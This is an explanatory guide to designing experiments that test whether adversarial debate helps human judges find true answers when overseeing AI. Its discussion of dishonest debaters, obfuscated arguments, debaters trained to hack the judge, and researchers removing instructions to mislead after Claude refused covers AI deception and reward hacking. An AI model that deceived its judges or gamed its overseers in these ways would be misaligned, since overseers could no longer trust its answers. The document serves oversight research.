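# Designing experiments that test whether adversarial debate helps people reach true answers

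## What a debate experiment is meant to find out

In a debate experiment, two informed debaters defend opposite answers to a question, and a less informed judge tries to work out which answer is right. The experimenters already know the correct answer. Researchers run these experiments to address scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems that know more or reason better than they do. A common way to train such systems is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a system's outputs and training steers the system toward outputs that earn high ratings. This fails when the raters cannot tell a true answer from one that only sounds true. Debate is one proposed remedy, and the experiments test whether it helps real people tell the difference.

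### The proposal and its premise

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems by having them debate each other. Two systems receive the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A person decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. Both debaters can be copies of one model that improves by playing against itself, as Go programs do. After training, the system can give its opening answer without a debate.

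The running example is a choice of vacation. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, and the judge leans toward Bali. The first debater objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. They don't discuss beaches or January temperatures, since each debater picks the line of attack most likely to win. This short exchange can stand in for the whole tree of arguments they could have had, because if a strong opponent could find no better attack, there probably was none.

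A result from complexity theory shows which problems debate could settle in principle. If a simple checking program H replaces the human judge, and its running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question q, then one AI system that offers supporting evidence x can establish claims of the form ∃x H(q, x), meaning that some x passes the check. Adding an opponent who may reply with any y extends this to claims of the form ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that some x passes the check whatever the reply. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, ideal debaters can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

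For example, suppose Alice states how many primes lie below some huge number and how many lie in each half of that range. If her total is false, her figure for at least one half must be false too, and Bob points to that half. They split that half in the same way and continue until a single number remains, and H checks whether it is prime. H can therefore catch a false total by checking only one number.

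Debate training depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The system is rewarded only for convincing the judge, so training pushes it toward honesty if the claim is true and teaches it to lie well if the claim is false.

Part of the claim is theoretical. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the original framework let the honest side simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which no real debater could do. The paper presents protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest opponent who can use exponentially more. A separate problem is the obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can feasibly find. A dishonest debater could use one without being caught, even by a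 flawless judge.

The idealized judge H never misreads the last step of the argument, but a person might. Irving and colleagues worried that judges would hold on to what they already believed, or fail to follow a debate even if they could check each step in isolation. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate training, and lists "good human input" as an assumption. Judges' random mistakes should average out over many training debates, but systematic ones will not, since a debater can learn to exploit them. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case to establish, and they name trial debates with known answers as one source of evidence.

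The 2018 paper could not show whether debate helps people, because the judge in its one formal experiment was a small neural network. Two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, revealing six pixels in total. The judge's accuracy was 88.9% with those pixels, compared with 59.4% with random pixels.

### People in every role

Language models in 2019 could not hold a real debate, but Irving and Askell (2019) argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that researchers did not have to wait for better models. If the uncertainty is about the human judge, people can play the debaters too, and the study becomes an ordinary social science experiment that needs no machine learning. Researchers can then ask, for a given task and judge, "is the winning debate strategy honest?"

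Irving and Askell thought debate would amplify a judge's strengths or weaknesses. A judge who can follow an argument and drop a bias once somebody points it out should reach better answers than they could alone. But if a judge welcomes any support for an existing belief, the debaters will learn to provide it, and the judge's answers should get worse. Irving and Askell suggested, only as an intuition, that debate improves answers above some threshold of judging ability and worsens them below it. They did not know which side of the threshold people fall on.

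Their informal trials show what can go wrong. In a debate on theoretical computer science, the layperson who had watched the whole debate misunderstood the question and picked the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In the next debate, they let a judge ask questions throughout, and all the judges identified the honest debater. Two anecdotes prove little, but they revealed a problem that theoretical work on PSPACE would not have.

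Irving and Askell acknowledged that human debaters may lie badly, from lack of practice or from distaste, and may give themselves away by hesitating. Judges who succeed against amateur liars might therefore still fail against a highly capable machine, but if they fail against amateurs, there is little reason to expect them to cope with the machine. Irving and Askell also hoped that relative findings, such as one debate format beating another, would carry over to future systems better than any absolute accuracy figure.

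The original reason for using human debaters no longer applies. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had the language model Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides and collected 507 decisions from human judges. Testing whether people judge well still requires human judges.

### Sandwiching

Debate is for questions that the supervisor cannot check, but an experimenter has to check the answer to tell whether debate worked. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed getting around this problem by "sandwiching" the AI system between two groups of people, one less capable than the system at some task and one more capable. The less capable group tries to get expert-quality work out of the system. In one of Cotra's examples, people who cannot code supervise a model that writes short programs.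 In another, people who know only English or only French supervise a model that translates.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a full experimental design. The non-experts may use any technique except getting help or written material from the experts, and they continue until they are confident in the result. Only then do the experts judge how well they did. This puts the non-experts in the position everyone would be in with a more capable future system, while still letting the experimenters find out about the mistakes. The paper also allows experimenters to use questions with established answers and replace the experts with an answer key, a shortcut that debate experiments have generally taken.

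In the trial run, participants chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering exam questions from many fields, or questions about a long story that they had only five minutes to consult. Participants with the assistant scored about 10 percentage points above the assistant alone, and up to 36 points above their own unaided accuracy. Each task had only five participants, and the researchers dropped one person from each group for doing too well unaided (84% on the exam questions, against 57% for the others). The exclusion was defensible, since the design requires participants who don't already know the answers. It also shows that experimenters have to measure the knowledge gap rather than assume it.

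Sandwiching works only while somebody can still check the answers. Cotra expected that techniques that succeed across several sandwiched tasks would have a good chance of still working when nobody can. That expectation is reasonable, but no sandwiching experiment can settle whether it is correct.

### One session from start to finish

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment that has become the model for sessions with human judges. The paper describes it as a variant of sandwiching in which skilled human debaters take the place of the AI system. Its one departure from the 2018 proposal is that one debater must defend the wrong answer. The proposal lets each debater choose what to argue, so both may give the same answer, but two people given that choice might both tell the truth out of habit. The procedure below comes from the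 paper, but the story details and probabilities are invented.

1. The experimenters take a question about a science fiction story, with its correct answer and a tempting wrong one. Why does the captain turn the ship around? Either the crew has mutinied (wrong) or she has learned that the cargo is alive (correct). They assign the two answers to the debaters at random. Both debaters can read the story, and the judge cannot.
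2. The judge reads the question and both answers and gives each a starting probability, here 50% and 50%.
3. The debaters write opening statements at the same time, each with up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 may be quotations that the software marks as genuine. The judge sees neither statement until both are in, because dishonest debaters often take longer.
4. The judge replies with questions or doubts and revises the probabilities, which the debaters can see. The living cargo now stands at 60%.
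5. The judge may stop here or accept a small deduction from the score for another round. This judge continues and asks about a noise in the hold. The honest debater quotes a line about scratching, the opponent blames it on mutineers in hiding, and the judge moves to 85%.
6. The judge ends the session, and the last probabilities become the verdict. The experimenters compare them with the ground truth. The judge favored the correct answer, so the session counts toward judge accuracy, and the figure of 85% goes into the analysis of confidence.

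In the real study, debates between people lasted 2.7 rounds on average and revealed about 3.5% of the story. Judges' final answers were correct 84% of the time.

### Four questions behind "debate works"

That 84% can support several different claims, and each needs a comparison of its own.

The most modest claim is that judges do better with a debate than alone. Judges who haven't read a story can do little better than guess about it, so a debate easily improves their accuracy, but so would almost any accurate excerpt. Questions about the real world are a harder test because judges already have opinions. Carro and colleagues used ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and their judges went from 41.3% correct before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = .028). This is a real improvement, but the judges started below chance, so a debate that merely confused them all into guessing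 would have raised their accuracy to 50%.

Beating a single adviser is a harder test for debate. The judge may only need an informed person to question, in which case the opponent adds nothing useful. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an answer that is correct half the time. The section on comparison conditions discusses which version of consultancy makes the comparison fair. Michael and colleagues found that judges were 74% accurate in consultancy and 84% accurate in debate (p = 0.04). In about half of the consultancy errors, a dishonest consultant had kept the decisive evidence from the judge, and an opponent would have had a strong reason to present it. Debate and consultancy also produced different results for Carro and colleagues, whose judges showed no gain from a consultant (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Studies with AI judges need both comparisons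 too, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate with consultancy and with a judge who sees only the answer.

Neither comparison shows what happens as debaters improve, and for overseeing future AI systems, the direction in which accuracy changes matters more than its level today. Let A(h, d) be judge accuracy when the honest debater has skill h and the dishonest debater has skill d. Accuracy should rise with h and fall with d, so the question is whether A(s, s) rises with s, meaning that equal improvement helps the honest debater more. Michael and colleagues could compare two skill levels because they also ran sessions with GPT-4, which they describe as a weak debater. With humans arguing instead of GPT-4, accuracy was higher in debate (84% versus 78%) but lower in consultancy (74% versus 80%). This is the hoped-for pattern, but it rests on only two skill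 levels, and neither difference was statistically significant. The consultancy result has some support from a 2024 study, cited in *Confirmation bias* (2025), in which stronger AI consultants won more agreement from judges and left them less accurate.

Finally, the result has to hold when debaters are trained to win. The 2018 proposal would give an AI system practice against one particular kind of judge over a vast number of debates, which is different from general skill. Michael and colleagues concede that their debaters may have missed a dishonest strategy that would break the protocol. Two other papers give grounds for concern. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that devices such as needless jargon moved human verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward whichever side used them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in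 RLAIF* (2026), which reports training with an AI judge, describes hacking the judge as the default outcome unless the protocol restricts the debaters.

The answers can differ within a single study. The figures in this table are invented, and assume enough sessions to rule out chance.

| Condition (invented data) | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 55% |
| Consultancy, practiced consultant | 76% |
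| Debate, novice debaters | 64% |
| Debate, practiced debaters | 70% |
| Debate, debaters trained against these judges | 53% |

With practiced debaters, debate beats the lone judge by 15 points but loses to the single adviser by 6. The honest side's success rate rises from 64% to 70% as novice debaters become practiced, but training debaters against the judges then leaves judges slightly worse off than with no help. A team that tested only the lone judge and the practiced debaters would report accurate numbers and a clear success, but would miss both the adviser's better result and the harm from training against the judges.

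## Choosing questions whose answers are known

A debate experiment, like any sandwiching study, needs questions that the experimenter can answer and the judge cannot, even though debate is meant for questions that nobody can check. Irving and Askell point out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that developers with a reliable source of truth could train AI systems on it directly and would not need debate. They suggest starting experiments with questions that only the experimenters can answer, then moving toward harder and more value-laden ones.

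Experimenters can sometimes use a question without knowing its answer, as long as they know something that should not affect it. In one experiment, researchers sent about 5,000 résumés to employers who had advertised jobs, and response rates for otherwise identical résumés differed depending on whether the name sounded white or African American. Nobody knows whether a particular applicant deserves a call, but most people would agree that the name should not decide it. A debate experiment could repeat the same case with each name and count how often the verdict changes.

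### Criteria for a question set

Irving and Askell list nine properties of a good debate task. They treat the last two as desirable extras.

| Criterion | What goes wrong without it | In the COVID-19 filter described below? |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenters know the true answer | Nobody can score the judge | No, the dataset supplies it |
| False answers are plausible | The honest side wins however poor the judge is | Yes |
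| Debaters know more than the judge | Asking the judge directly would do as well | No |
| A full proof is longer than the debate | One debater can simply write out the proof | No |
| The judge can check some facts | The judge has nothing to go on, as with a hidden coin flip | Yes |
| No "tells" | Tone or hesitation exposes the liar | Yes, for the wording of claims |
| Enough questions and people | Chance swamps the result | No |
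| Known biases | The study cannot show whether debate corrects a bias | Yes |
| Realism | The result may not carry over to real uses | Yes |

Few question sets have all nine, and the first two conflict, since a firmly established answer often leaves no believable alternative. In Irving and Askell's own prototype, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, while the judge saw only the rectangles they drew and the one pixel each revealed at the end. Photographs are plentiful, the answer is certain, and the judge starts with no opinion. But the task is unrealistic, and a judge can bypass the debate by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, which is much harder for someone inventing the picture. Questions about which of two gambles to take can require too little argument, because if a short expected-value calculation proves the answer, the dishonest debater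 has little left to dispute.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, turned the criteria into a screening test for claims about COVID-19. They had the language model GPT-4o check each claim against six requirements:

1. The false version sounds as convincing as the true one.
2. People's existing beliefs might affect their first judgment.
3. Reliable sources can settle the claim.
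4. The wording does not give the answer away.
5. Fact-checkers face claims like it in practice.
6. The claim is neither vague nor likely to go out of date.

The researchers then selected 121 claims by hand. The sixth requirement is not on Irving and Askell's list, but a study of real-world facts needs it because a claim that was true in 2020 may be false now. The fourth requirement differs from the original "no tells" criterion, which concerned the lying debater's voice and timing, and a study needs both. The filter has no test for length, so a single good citation might settle some of the claims.

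### What each source of questions offers

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) introduces a dataset used in many debate experiments, with 6,737 multiple-choice questions about stories and articles of up to 6,000 words. Hired writers read a whole text, wrote ten questions with four answers each, and earned bonuses for difficult questions. Five people then read each question and its answers, had 40 seconds to skim or search the text, and had five more seconds to choose. Another three to five people read the whole text without a time limit. A question stayed in the dataset only if one answer received a majority of the labels and most of the untimed readers called the question answerable and unambiguous. The remaining questions that most of the timed group got wrong form the HARD subset, which is half the dataset.

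Questions in the HARD subset are hard to look up in 45 seconds. This suits debate, because one quotation probably won't settle them, but it doesn't measure how hard they are for a judge who never sees the story. Michael and colleagues filtered the subset further, keeping only science fiction stories and questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly. They also dropped questions that those readers thought a sentence or two could settle. For the wrong answer, they used the option that the readers most often named as the most tempting.

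Two of those filters use unreliable ratings. Pang and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The readers' answers scored 0.71, but their ratings of how much context a question needed scored 0.12, and their choices of best distractor 0.21. With only three people voting, the "best" distractor may be one person's hunch. The questions also call for interpretation, often of a character's feelings or motives, so some of the answers are arguable.

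Physics puzzles have more definite answers. Michael and colleagues discuss earlier debate experiments that drew mainly on *Thinking Physics*, a book of simple questions with counterintuitive answers. An expert can explain the right answer, and a layperson's intuition suggests a plausible wrong one. But the book has a limited number of puzzles, some judges may have seen them before, and the debaters in those experiments had no source text to quote. The experiments also revealed the problem of obfuscated arguments. Michael and colleagues did not find this problem significant with stories, so a team that tests only stories could miss it.

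Researchers can use claims from a public controversy to test whether debate works on people who already have opinions. Rahman and colleagues took theirs from CheckCOVID, a dataset in which experts label claims against journal articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. The expert labels are independent of the debate researchers, but some claims are matters of degree, such as the claim that "stealth transmissions" play only a minor role in the spread of the virus. The researchers also found accurate sources easily but often had to hunt for misleading ones, so the honest debater may have had better material. That imbalance is realistic, but it makes the judge's task easier than it would be if the dishonest debater had equally good material.

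In a detective story, the author supplies the solution. Liu and colleagues chose such stories because both debaters work from the same fixed evidence, which supports competing interpretations. Readers had voted online on which suspects were guilty, and the researchers used the innocent suspect with the highest net guilt vote as the wrong answer. This is probably the best method in use for choosing a wrong answer, because it relies on mistakes readers made rather than guesses about what might tempt them. However, the study used only four stories, so a quirk in one could affect about a quarter of the data.

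Researchers can also write their own questions. Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements, ten for each of ten little-known developments in science and technology. Each false statement fits a false belief about the topic as a whole. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic aircraft never existed will readily accept that US policy on them in the 1970s concerned exploratory research, when it restricted an existing market. This lets the experimenters predict who will start out wrong. But the experimenters also decide what is true, how tempting the false statement is, and whether debate worked, so an outside expert should check the answer key.

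### Two fixed answers or an open question

All of these recent studies give the judge two options, exactly one of which is supposed to be correct. This makes scoring simple, and a judge who guesses is right half the time. Single claims that the judge marks true or false need more care, because the mix of true and false claims can be uneven. In a supplementary test with AI judges, Rahman and colleagues used 146 true and 37 false climate claims, so a judge who always answered "true" would have been right about 80% of the time. For their human judges, they balanced true and false COVID-19 claims.

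Two answers may also be compatible. In the invented session about the spaceship captain, the crew might have mutinied because the cargo was alive, which would make both answers defensible. Carro and colleagues worried that their AI debaters would drift toward the same position in different words because they had been trained to be truthful, so they required each debater to stay consistent with a broader true or false stance.

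Fixed options probably make judging easier than it would be in real use. The judge knows that one of two answers is right, which a real supervisor would not know, and the dishonest debater has to defend a wrong answer that someone else wrote. In an open-ended debate, the dishonest debater could choose the wrong answer that is easiest to defend. The experimenters would then need experts to grade whatever answers the debaters gave, including partly correct ones, and would have to decide what to do when both gave the same answer. Michael and colleagues recommend that future AI debaters generate their own answers. An easier intermediate step is to let the dishonest debater choose among several prepared wrong answers, such as the three that the reading dataset already has for each question.

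### Wrong answer keys and the accuracy ceiling

If the answer key is wrong, a judge who picks the true answer is marked wrong. In the reading dataset, the question writer's own answer differed from the final label on about 4% of questions. When Pang and colleagues gave a sample of questions to new readers, the majority answer matched the label on 97.0% of the easier questions but only 89.1% of the HARD ones. Part of that gap may arise because selecting questions that people get wrong under a time limit also selects questions with wrong or arguable labels.

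Michael and colleagues used this kind of error to estimate the highest accuracy their judges could reach. After each session, the debaters, who had read the story, rated the official answer from 1 (definitely wrong) to 5 (definitely right). They gave a 3, meaning that the question was arguable, 10% of the time, a 2 in 1% of cases and a 1 in 2%. Suppose that a judge who always finds the truth scores half the points on arguable questions and none on questions with a wrong key. If *a* is the share of arguable questions and *w* the share with a wrong key, the ceiling is

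1 − *w* − *a*/2 = 1 − 0.03 − 0.05 = 92%.

The published figure is "about 92.5%", and rounding in the percentages could explain the difference. By this estimate, the 84% accuracy in debates between people was about eight points below the maximum.

The estimate counts every question rated 4 or 5 as sound, although a 4 suggests some doubt. It relies on ratings that debaters gave after arguing for one side and seeing the official answer. It also assumes that nobody can guess a mistaken key, which Michael and colleagues doubted. Their error analysis supports this doubt. A ceiling of 92% implies about 12 lost verdicts in 154 debates, but they attributed only 13% of the roughly two dozen mistaken verdicts, or about three, to bad questions. The true ceiling was therefore probably higher.

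Errors in the answer key also shrink the measured difference between conditions when both use the same questions. Let *e* be the share of questions with a wrong key, counting each arguable question as half. A judge who finds the truth with probability *p* scores *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p* on average. With *e* at 8%, a real gap of 10 points between debate and consultancy appears as 8.4 points. If each condition has its own questions, a worse answer key in one could create a difference where there is none.

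### Guessing what the question writer meant

Michael and colleagues told judges to choose the answer that the question writer had marked as correct. That is the true answer if the question is sound, but if it is flawed, the judge has to work out what the writer was thinking. One question asked for the specialties of a Red Doctor and a Green Doctor, which in the story are medicine and surgery, but the two options were "Blood, Brain" and "Unknown". One debater pointed this out and argued about what the writer must have believed. The judge, who reported being "deeply confused", gave "Unknown" a 60% probability and received credit for a correct verdict.

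Judges can make guesses about the question's writer even before the debate starts. In one session, the judge leaned slightly toward the correct answer because it seemed too clever for a writer to have invented as a distractor. Such guesses can raise measured accuracy without help from the debate, and they would be useless in practice. When someone asks an AI system an ambiguous question, the right reading depends on that person's situation and purposes, and the debaters may have to ask about them. An experimenter can limit the problem by letting judges flag a question as having two right answers or none, and by asking them to explain each verdict. The experimenter can then check whether the result holds without the verdicts that relied on guesses about the writer.

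### Checking for leaked answers

A judge may already know the answer or be able to infer it from the question alone. Questions about fiction reduce this risk, and asking judges to state their probabilities at the start is a quick way to check for it. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges' starting probabilities were between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates, and between 35% and 65% in 97%. No judge saw two questions about the same story, because the first debate could have revealed the answer to the second question.

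Pilot participants should pick an answer as well as state a probability, because someone who says 50% can still have a hunch that beats chance. On real-world topics, the accuracy of these picks is often some way above or below chance. Before any argument, judges in the study by Rahman and colleagues were right 61% to 63% of the time, while those in the study by Carro and colleagues were below chance. Experimenters should check accuracy on each question separately, because an average of 50% could also come from a set in which everyone knows half the answers and chooses the distractor on the rest.

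AI judges need a separate check, because a language model may already be able to answer questions that are obscure to people. On the science questions by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 chose the true statement 84.9% of the time before reading a debate. Hiding a story from an AI judge doesn't help if the model was trained on it. Michael and colleagues used public-domain stories from Project Gutenberg and thought GPT-4 had probably been trained on them. This did no harm in their study, because GPT-4 only debated and had the full text, but it could have spoiled a test with GPT-4 as the judge. The simplest check is to ask the model the question without the story, though using new, unpublished stories is safer.

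The wording of the answer options can also reveal which one is correct. Pang and colleagues trained models on questions and answer options without the texts, and the best model scored 43.3% on the full test set and 38.2% on HARD questions, compared with 25% for guessing on either. The training and test questions came from largely different writers, so the model was probably not just learning particular writers' habits. Reducing four options to two can strengthen or weaken such clues, so experimenters should repeat the test on the pairs they use.

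### A pilot procedure for accepting or rejecting a question

The procedure below combines these checks. Its cutoffs are suggestions. People who take part in it should not later judge debates on the same questions.

1. Write down the question, both answers and the evidence for the key. Reject the question if both answers could be true, if neither is, or if the answer depends on an unstated date.
2. Give the question and the full source to three qualified people who have not seen the key. Let them answer "both", "neither" or "unclear". Keep the question only if all three choose the official answer.
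3. Ask another informed person to build the best case for the wrong answer. Reject the question if that person finds nothing to work with, or comes to think that the official answer is arguable. Agreement among readers is not enough, since every untimed reader had agreed on the questions that Michael and colleagues used, and debaters still gave 13% of the official answers a rating of 3 or lower.
4. Ask someone to write the shortest convincing proof of the correct answer. If it fits into one opening statement, reject the question.
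5. Show only the question and answers to 20 people like the intended judges, and have each of them pick an answer, state a probability and give a reason. Reject the question if 15 or more are right, or five or fewer. A question on which people are truly guessing will fail this test about 4% of the time. One that 75% of people can answer unaided will still pass almost 40% of the time, so more people are better if the budget allows. A study of prior beliefs should keep questions on which people lean one way and record the lean.
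6. If a language model will judge, ask it the question several times without the source, with the answers in both orders. Reject the question if the model reliably picks the right answer. Then test the whole set for clues in the wording with a model that sees only questions and answers.
7. Fix the list before the first real debate, and report how many questions failed each step. If a debater later finds a mistake in the key, keep that session in the main analysis and report the result without it as well. Otherwise, the experimenters could end up removing mostly the questions that judges got wrong, which would inflate judge accuracy.

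## Making the debaters know more than the judge

A pilot can show that people cannot answer a question unaided, but the experimenters still have to decide what the debaters should have that the judge lacks. The judge could lack a document, the time to read one, a skill such as programming, or general ability. Each choice imitates a different way an AI system might know more than its supervisor.

| What the judge lacks | Future situation it imitates | Main weakness |
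|---|---|---|
| The source text, apart from quotes the debaters reveal | A system has read far more than its supervisor ever could | The judge can follow all the reasoning once the facts are out |
| Time with the source text | A supervisor could check any one answer but has too many to check | The judge may skim the text and ignore the debaters |
| A skill, such as programming | A system understands things that no human expert does | Debaters must argue well for false answers at that level |
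| General ability (a weaker model judges stronger ones) | A system reasons better than its supervisor on most subjects | A model may make different mistakes from a human judge |

Hiding a text from the judge is the easiest of these to control, since each new story gives the debaters knowledge the judge lacks. Software can mark the debaters' quotes as genuine, as in the session about the spaceship captain, so the dishonest debater cannot pass off an invented passage as real.

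Verified quotes give the judge guaranteed facts, which the supervisor of a very capable system may not have. The quotes may also account for much of the benefit of debate. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that people who could not see the story were 60% accurate alone, 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate. But Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) point out in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments were more accurate with quotes alone than with quotes and arguments together.

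### Two early null results

The earliest experiments on the QuALITY reading questions left a smaller gap between what the debaters and the judges knew, and found no benefit from arguments. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), judges could look at the whole story for 90 seconds. The arguments came from fourteen freelance writers who had already read the stories. For each question, one writer argued for the correct answer and another for a wrong one, in up to 500 characters with one to three excerpts from the story. The judges, 194 online workers, earned $0.15 per question and another $0.40 if they were right. They saw either the story alone, the story with both sides' excerpts, or the story with the excerpts and the arguments.

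Judges were more accurate with the excerpts, but adding the arguments didn't help further. In about half of the questions, the wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these, judges were 68.0% accurate with the story alone, 73.3% with the excerpts added, and 71.7% with the arguments as well. The ranking was the same on the remaining questions. In a follow-up survey of 91 workers, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or had stopped using them after finding them too misleading. The exact time limit probably mattered little, since pilot judges did about equally well with 60, 90 or 120 seconds.

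One possible reason for the failure was that neither writer had to answer the other. The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), therefore added a counter-argument from each side. The researchers hired 32 judges, kept the 16 who did best in a pilot, and gave them five minutes for each judgment. Every judge saw the story and the excerpts, and could abstain if unsure.

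Arguments again made no significant difference. Without them, judges were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time. With arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The researchers then changed the payments so that judges were better off abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure. The share of correct answers fell to 66.7% without arguments and 64.7% with them, and the share of wrong answers was about 13% to 14% either way. Badly written arguments probably don't explain these results, though the evidence for this comes from the researchers' own ratings. They scored a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average and found that 85% to 90% of the counter-arguments clearly responded to the other side.

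The two studies used a demanding comparison, because judges in the follow-up's control group already had the evidence that both sides had picked. The results show that arguments added nothing to that evidence, but a debate could still help someone who would otherwise have neither the arguments nor the evidence.

### Why later debates did better

Michael and colleagues used questions from the same dataset, but their judges did better with debate than with a single adviser. They suggest three reasons why their result differed: their judges knew less, their debates could run longer, and their judges could ask questions. Later experiments let us partly check each reason.

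The size of the knowledge gap is the best-supported explanation. Judges who could skim the story were already about 68% accurate, while those who never saw it started near 50% and had to rely on the debaters. Experiments with AI judges, described below, also show that debate helps less as the judge's own ability rises. But limited room for improvement can't fully explain the null results. Judges at 75% accuracy gained nothing from the arguments, though they could still have gained about 14 points if the 89% agreement between new readers and the official answers to HARD questions carries over.

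The evidence that longer debates help is weaker. A second round did not help in the follow-up by Parrish and colleagues, and Kenton and colleagues found no significant effect when they cut AI debates from three rounds to one. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges were equally accurate whether the researchers had trained the debaters for one turn or two.

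These tests don't fully answer Michael and colleagues' argument that debaters are more careful when there might always be another round in which an opponent could expose a false claim. If they are right, the threat of another round could matter even in a debate that ends early. Comparing one-round and two-round debates doesn't test that threat, because both have a fixed last statement that nobody can answer.

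Khan and colleagues compared debates with and without questions from the judge and found no improvement from allowing them, whether the judge was a human or an AI. Questions could still matter when debaters are evasive or the judge misunderstands the dispute, but there is little reason to think they explain the whole difference between the studies.

Most of the later debaters also had experience in competitive debating, whereas the earlier writers were freelancers. Unlike the earlier work, the study by Michael and colleagues had no condition in which judges saw both sides' quotes without the arguments, so its results cannot show how much the arguments contributed. Debate beat consultancy even though consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did (5.8% against 3.5%), so the amount of quotation doesn't explain the difference. The choice of quotes might, because a dishonest consultant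 could choose every quote the judge saw, while a dishonest debater had an opponent who could quote the story too.

Because all these features changed together, the result can't be attributed to any one of them alone. A direct test would keep the questions and debaters the same and randomly vary whether judges can skim the story, whether the debate has a fixed length, and whether judges may ask questions. A team that can't run all eight combinations should start by varying access to the story.

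### Judges who cannot program

A judge who can't see the story lacks some facts but could understand them. In 2024, a group at New York University tried to create a gap in understanding instead. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots in which people with no programming experience judged questions about code. The judge saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to choose the correct output. GPT-4 had written the incorrect ones. Judges could use a search engine, but on average they visited less than one site per session.

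Each pilot had five judges, who each took part in two debates and two consultancies, making ten sessions of each kind. The first pilot used fairly easy programming problems and GPT-4 Turbo. The second used problems at the level of a job interview and Claude 3 Opus. Claude refused to help when its instructions hinted at lying, so the researchers removed all explicit instructions to mislead. They also gave the honest side a step-by-step record of the program's execution and the dishonest side a version that another copy of Claude had altered to support the wrong output, but these records made little difference.

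Easy questions made poor tests because the dishonest side had no plausible case. One question involved a function that counted the sentences beginning with "I" in a text, with "Hello world" as the input. The consultant who had to defend an answer of 1 appealed to an abstract, metaphorical reading of the code. In another session, a debater admitted that its own answer was implausible. Some judges didn't need the debaters, and one did the calculation unaided. The knowledge gap between debaters and judges was therefore smaller than the judges' lack of training suggested.

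On harder questions, the models on both sides made too many mistakes. One consultant asserted that 14 was less than 5 and would not explain why. A judge could catch such a lie without learning anything about the program. When the honest side makes mistakes, the judge may reject a correct answer for a good reason.

The team dropped the project in that form but did not count the result as evidence against debate. Judges were so accurate in consultancy that the researchers doubted the experiment had created the danger they wanted to study, a system that could exploit a person's ignorance. The models they used mostly could not do this. The researchers' reading is fair, and ten sessions per condition could not have settled much. Models have since become better at code, which should reduce the honest side's mistakes, but an experimenter would still need a model willing and able to defend a false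 answer well.

### When nothing is hidden

Using weaker AI models as judges makes it inexpensive to test many kinds of gap between debaters and judge. Kenton and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a leading model in 2024, debate 128 questions from each of nine datasets. Three datasets came with an article that only the debaters could read. Five covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science and gave the judge the same information as the debaters, so the judge's only disadvantage was lower ability. One used images that everyone could see. The judges were Gemma 7B (the weakest), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

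When judges couldn't see the article, all of them except Gemma were more accurate after a debate than when answering directly. Giving the judge the article worked better still, so some useful information was lost in the debate.

When nothing was hidden from the judge in the text-only tasks, most of the benefit disappeared. Debate helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), but its effect on Gemini 1.0 Pro was not statistically significant (p = 0.1). Gemma and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the latter judging copies of itself, did worse with debate than without it. Debate had no significant effect on the image questions (p = 0.11). With this many comparisons, one p-value of 0.037 is weak evidence that debate helps. Kenton and colleagues suspect that judging debates was unfamiliar to these models, whose training had favored direct answers, and that further training might help.

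Their review of 12 logic problems that the strongest judge got wrong after a debate suggests another reason. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, and the honest debater had often already identified the flaw in the opponent's argument. A judge can use a missing fact as soon as a debater supplies it, but may not recognize a correct objection without the skill to evaluate it.

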